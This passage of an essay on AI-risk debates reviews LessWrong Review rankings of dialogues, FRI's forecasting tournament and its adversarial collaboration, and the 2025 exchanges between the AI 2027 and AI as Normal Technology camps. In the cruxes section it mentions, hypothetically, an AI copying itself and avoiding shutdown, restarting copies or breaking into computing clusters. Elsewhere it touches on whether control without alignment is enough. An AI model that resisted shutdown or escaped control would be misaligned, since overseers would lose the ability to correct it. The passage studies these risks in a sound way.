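Even without that check, writing the other side had some effect on Yudkowsky. Late in the dialogue, OpenPhil presses Eliezer on whether the forecast is useless or just too late. Eliezer concedes that the complaint is partly fair and says he noticed this while writing the exchange. He then separates two claims, that the method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and that a different model of his own suggests an earlier date. A commenter who sided with OpenPhil on this point also thought the 2050 forecast was too late but, unlike Eliezer,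 accepted it as a soft upper limit.

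## Whether dialogues change minds, and how readers rate them

LessWrong's users have rated several of these dialogues in the LessWrong Review, a yearly vote on posts that are at least a year old. In the vote on posts from 2023, *AI Timelines* ranked highest among them, at ninth. Davis's debate between Simplicia and Doomimir came 15th, Karnofsky's summary of his discussion with Soares came 39th, and the chat between Alexander and Yudkowsky came 142nd. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* numbers its list from 0, so each post's number there is one lower than its rank here.

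### How the Review works

LessWrong users nominate posts, write reviews of them and then vote. They wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, of which 209 received both a review and a positive vote total. A total of 408 people voted. LessWrong displays the top 50 posts in a permanent collection, which includes three of the four dialogues.

Votes from users with more karma count for more. In earlier years the team tripled the votes of everyone with at least 1,000 karma. For 2023 it used a multiplier that rises by one each time a voter's karma roughly doubles. Most long-term users have a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few reach 14. Going from 6 to 14 would take roughly 256 times as much karma and make a vote count 2.3 times as much. The ranking therefore leans towards the taste of established users, but less than it would if votes were weighted in proportion to karma.

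The ranking is weak evidence about the format. Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Soares and Cotra would attract readers whatever they wrote, and a vote for *AI Timelines* doesn't show whether the voter valued its forecasts or liked seeing three people question each other. Davis's debate is a partial exception, since Simplicia was not a famous name that could attract votes.

The vote also leaves out most of the dialogues that didn't work. About nine in ten of the year's posts got no nominations. Kwa's dialogue about his year at MIRI isn't in the ranking, which means only that it didn't get enough support to reach the final list. A dull exchange between two unknown users would be missing for the same reason, so the results can't show how good a typical dialogue is.

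Soares's *Truth and Advantage*, the notes that started his discussion with Karnofsky, has a score of 192, far below Karnofsky's summary of the same disagreement. The summary is clearer and covers more, which may be why voters preferred it. But Karnofsky could write it only because he had spent months finding out what Soares meant.

The LessWrong reviewer who placed himself between Cotra and Kokotajlo thought *AI Timelines* held up well because most of the considerations in it still seemed relevant more than a year later. One was whether clumsy AI systems that speed up AI research could quickly become more general. Like the participants, he didn't credit the dialogue with shortening his forecast.

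### Dialogues in the 2024 Review

The next Review ended in early 2026. *Voting results for the 2024 Review* counts 363 voters, 4,826 posts and 671 nominations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came first and wrote six of the top 50 posts.

Two dialogues made the top 50, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* and *The Standard Analogy*. Both are sequels by Davis, who again wrote every line. LessWrong's short summaries of the other chosen posts describe no exchanges between real opponents. This was the first full year in which any user could start a dialogue on the site, so the result is poor for the feature. It is unclear whether people wrote few good dialogues that year or nobody as well known as Cotra or Yudkowsky took part in one.

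Davis was also the reviewer LessWrong users disagreed with most that year. Voters still rated his dialogues highly enough to put them in the top 50, which suggests that some voters can value a piece without sharing its author's judgement.

Voters had 500 points each to spend in the 2024 Review. A commenter on the announcement, *Are we full of bullshit?*, objected that only very active users would have read enough posts to use all their points, and expected to raise some of their own votes just to spend the points. This would add to the influence that established users already have. LessWrong has not yet voted on posts from 2025, because they have to be a year old first.

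Measuring persuasion requires comparing forecasts the same people make before and after they argue. Votes on a dialogue's quality, however accurate, don't measure persuasion, because a reader can admire a dialogue without changing any beliefs.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, collected such forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on particular threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. FRI gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts.

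Experts and superforecasters discussed questions about existential risk for four months, and neither group materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts were more pessimistic throughout, especially about AI over the long run. A summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

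If participants had treated each other's opinions as evidence, their views should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. The same people also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

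The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Anyone who expects the danger to come abruptly at the end, as Yudkowsky did in 2021, will make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones, whether or not they are biased. The forecasters' mistake about other people's opinions is harder to explain this way.

By 2025, 38 near-term questions out of 172 had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. A clear difference would have given outsiders a reason to trust the more accurate group's long-range forecasts a little more.

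The olympiad that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on was among the surprises. Longterm Wiki reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the gold medal it won in 2025. Both men had given higher chances, though on slightly different terms. The superforecasters evidently underestimated progress in AI despite their general skill at forecasting, but one question doesn't show that their estimate of the chance of extinction is also too low.

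### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed the tournament with a smaller adversarial collaboration about AI alone. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose a procedure for investigating their disagreement together. This one ran in April and May 2023, and FRI reported on it in 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

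FRI recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. FRI found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

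Their main task was to find cruxes that would resolve soon, usually by 2030, and that they expected to change their forecasts for 2100 the most. The project was a much longer and more formal version of what Habryka tried with three forecasters in one afternoon. The groups' median forecasts were as follows.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
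| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Almost all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, but the two medians moved by more similar amounts when measured in odds. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics' at the end.

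The arguments may explain little of this small convergence. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to anything they heard in the project. FRI had also picked people because their views were far apart, and such people often give slightly less extreme answers when asked again. No comparison group made the same forecasts without the discussion, so the figures don't show how much of the convergence came from persuasion.

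### What the cruxes could explain

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems) or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said such a finding would shift their views. The concerned participants would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

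Both sides therefore cared about the answer, yet FRI expected one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. An invented example helps explain why so little. Suppose the concerned side gives a dangerous finding a 50% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it happened and 15% if it didn't, which averages to 20%. The sceptics give the finding a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 0.3% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't, which averages to 0.12%.

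The gap starts at about 19.9 points. If no finding comes, it shrinks to 14.9. If a finding comes, the sceptics more than double their estimate, but the concerned side also becomes more worried, and the gap grows to 24.7. Someone who thinks the finding has a 30% chance, halfway between the two sides, would expect a gap of 0.3 × 24.7 + 0.7 × 14.9, or about 17.8 points. So answering even a question that matters a great deal to both sides would close only about a tenth of the gap on average.

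FRI makes the related point that if people could name one question that would probably end their disagreement, they would already disagree less. Its researchers had still hoped to find better questions than they did, and asked readers to suggest some.

The groups also tended to have different cruxes. The concerned side's best ones were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Much of what would persuade one group would not persuade the other. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were weak cruxes for both groups, even though people argue about them constantly.

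One highly informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following well-informed peers is often sensible. But if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds first, an argument that privately persuades one person may have no visible effect on the group.

Some questions were also too imprecise. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report asked whether an AI could satisfy one of them just by starting a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. The participants in *AI Timelines* also found stage 5 of Kokotajlo's scenario too imprecise.

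### Why the gap remained

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) considered whether the two sides had simply misunderstood each other or not tried hard enough. It found moderate evidence against this, because participants had put in many hours and could summarise the opposing arguments well. But a commenter on FRI's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's first point, which was that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. This is a large omission, because the missing point reverses which side is relying on a long chain of events.

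The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected very capable AI by 2100, and they put the chance of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years, including extinction and severe falls in population or well-being, at 30% and 40%. The concerned group thought most of this risk fell before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the whole 1,000 years. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

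FRI traced some of this disagreement to broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

Readers disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments in general or only about AI, in which case it might be making an exception for an idea it was attached to. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen.

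A third reader accepted that explanation and still sided with the sceptics. The reader wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so it is a very bad sign when one fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. The reader would have felt differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%. The reader also thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, since being right would make its members some of the most important people in history.

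This is a serious objection, but it relies heavily on a forecasting record built on questions that resolve within a few years. The follow-up to the tournament found that superforecasters had no overall advantage over experts even on such questions.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account of the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change more minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, found that about 34% reported a change in belief and 24% reported none. Another 41% or so gave complicated answers, for example that each theory had "evolved a bit". Those scholars were describing their own past views, so the figures may overstate how often they changed their minds. They could also run new studies together,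 whereas FRI's participants were arguing about events that hadn't happened yet.

### Exchanges outside LessWrong in 2025

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a rival account of AI's future, *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual growth like that which followed electricity and the internet.

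Members of the two camps debated each other in pairs. Then, in November 2025, five of them published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They wrote that they had more in common than readers might expect.

An AI-generated abstract of *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* lists the main points of agreement. Both sides thought AI would matter at least about as much to the economy as the internet has. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, so developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself without anyone watching. They also wanted developers to disclose more and accept independent audits, and governments to be able to track what AI companies are doing. They still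 supported the spread of useful AI through the economy.

According to the same abstract, AI systems will keep failing at routine tasks until at least 2029, but the statement more likely treats this as something both sides consider possible. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was still 2027 at the start of 2025, so he could hardly have agreed to a firm forecast that AI would still be so unreliable two years after that.

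Most of the agreement is about what people should do in the next few years, and the two sides can support the same policies for different reasons. For example, an audit is useful both to someone who fears superintelligence and to someone who fears an unreliable product. Unlike a dialogue, a joint piece requires every author to accept the final wording, so readers see what the authors agreed on but not who objected to what or whether anyone changed a forecast.

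The larger disputes remain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side argues against six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is a meaningless or impossible idea, and that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without aligning it. It also thinks governments should not set aside a risk because it is speculative or because it isn't yet immediate.

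People could accept the joint statement and still disagree about control. Someone who agrees that training alone won't make AI safe might conclude that adding outside controls will be enough, or that nothing available yet will be.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reaches a similar conclusion from conversations on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals, and traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to different beliefs about causes. If that is right, people could agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about what those systems will lead to.

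Narayanan also discussed the pace of AI progress with Cotra in *Asterisk*. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, apparently describing that conversation, reports that Narayanan expects AGI to take longer than people think and to come only after AI has been used extensively in the real world. He would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

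In her review of *AI Timelines*, Cotra had said that almost the same thing, an assistant for booking flights and restaurants, would have shortened her forecast further. Two people with very different expectations had thus identified a product that would shorten both their timelines. FRI's 22 participants worked for eight weeks and found few questions that mattered so clearly to both sides.

The test still needs a more exact definition, because users could reasonably disagree about whether any agent on sale by 2026 was general enough, or needed little enough supervision, to count.
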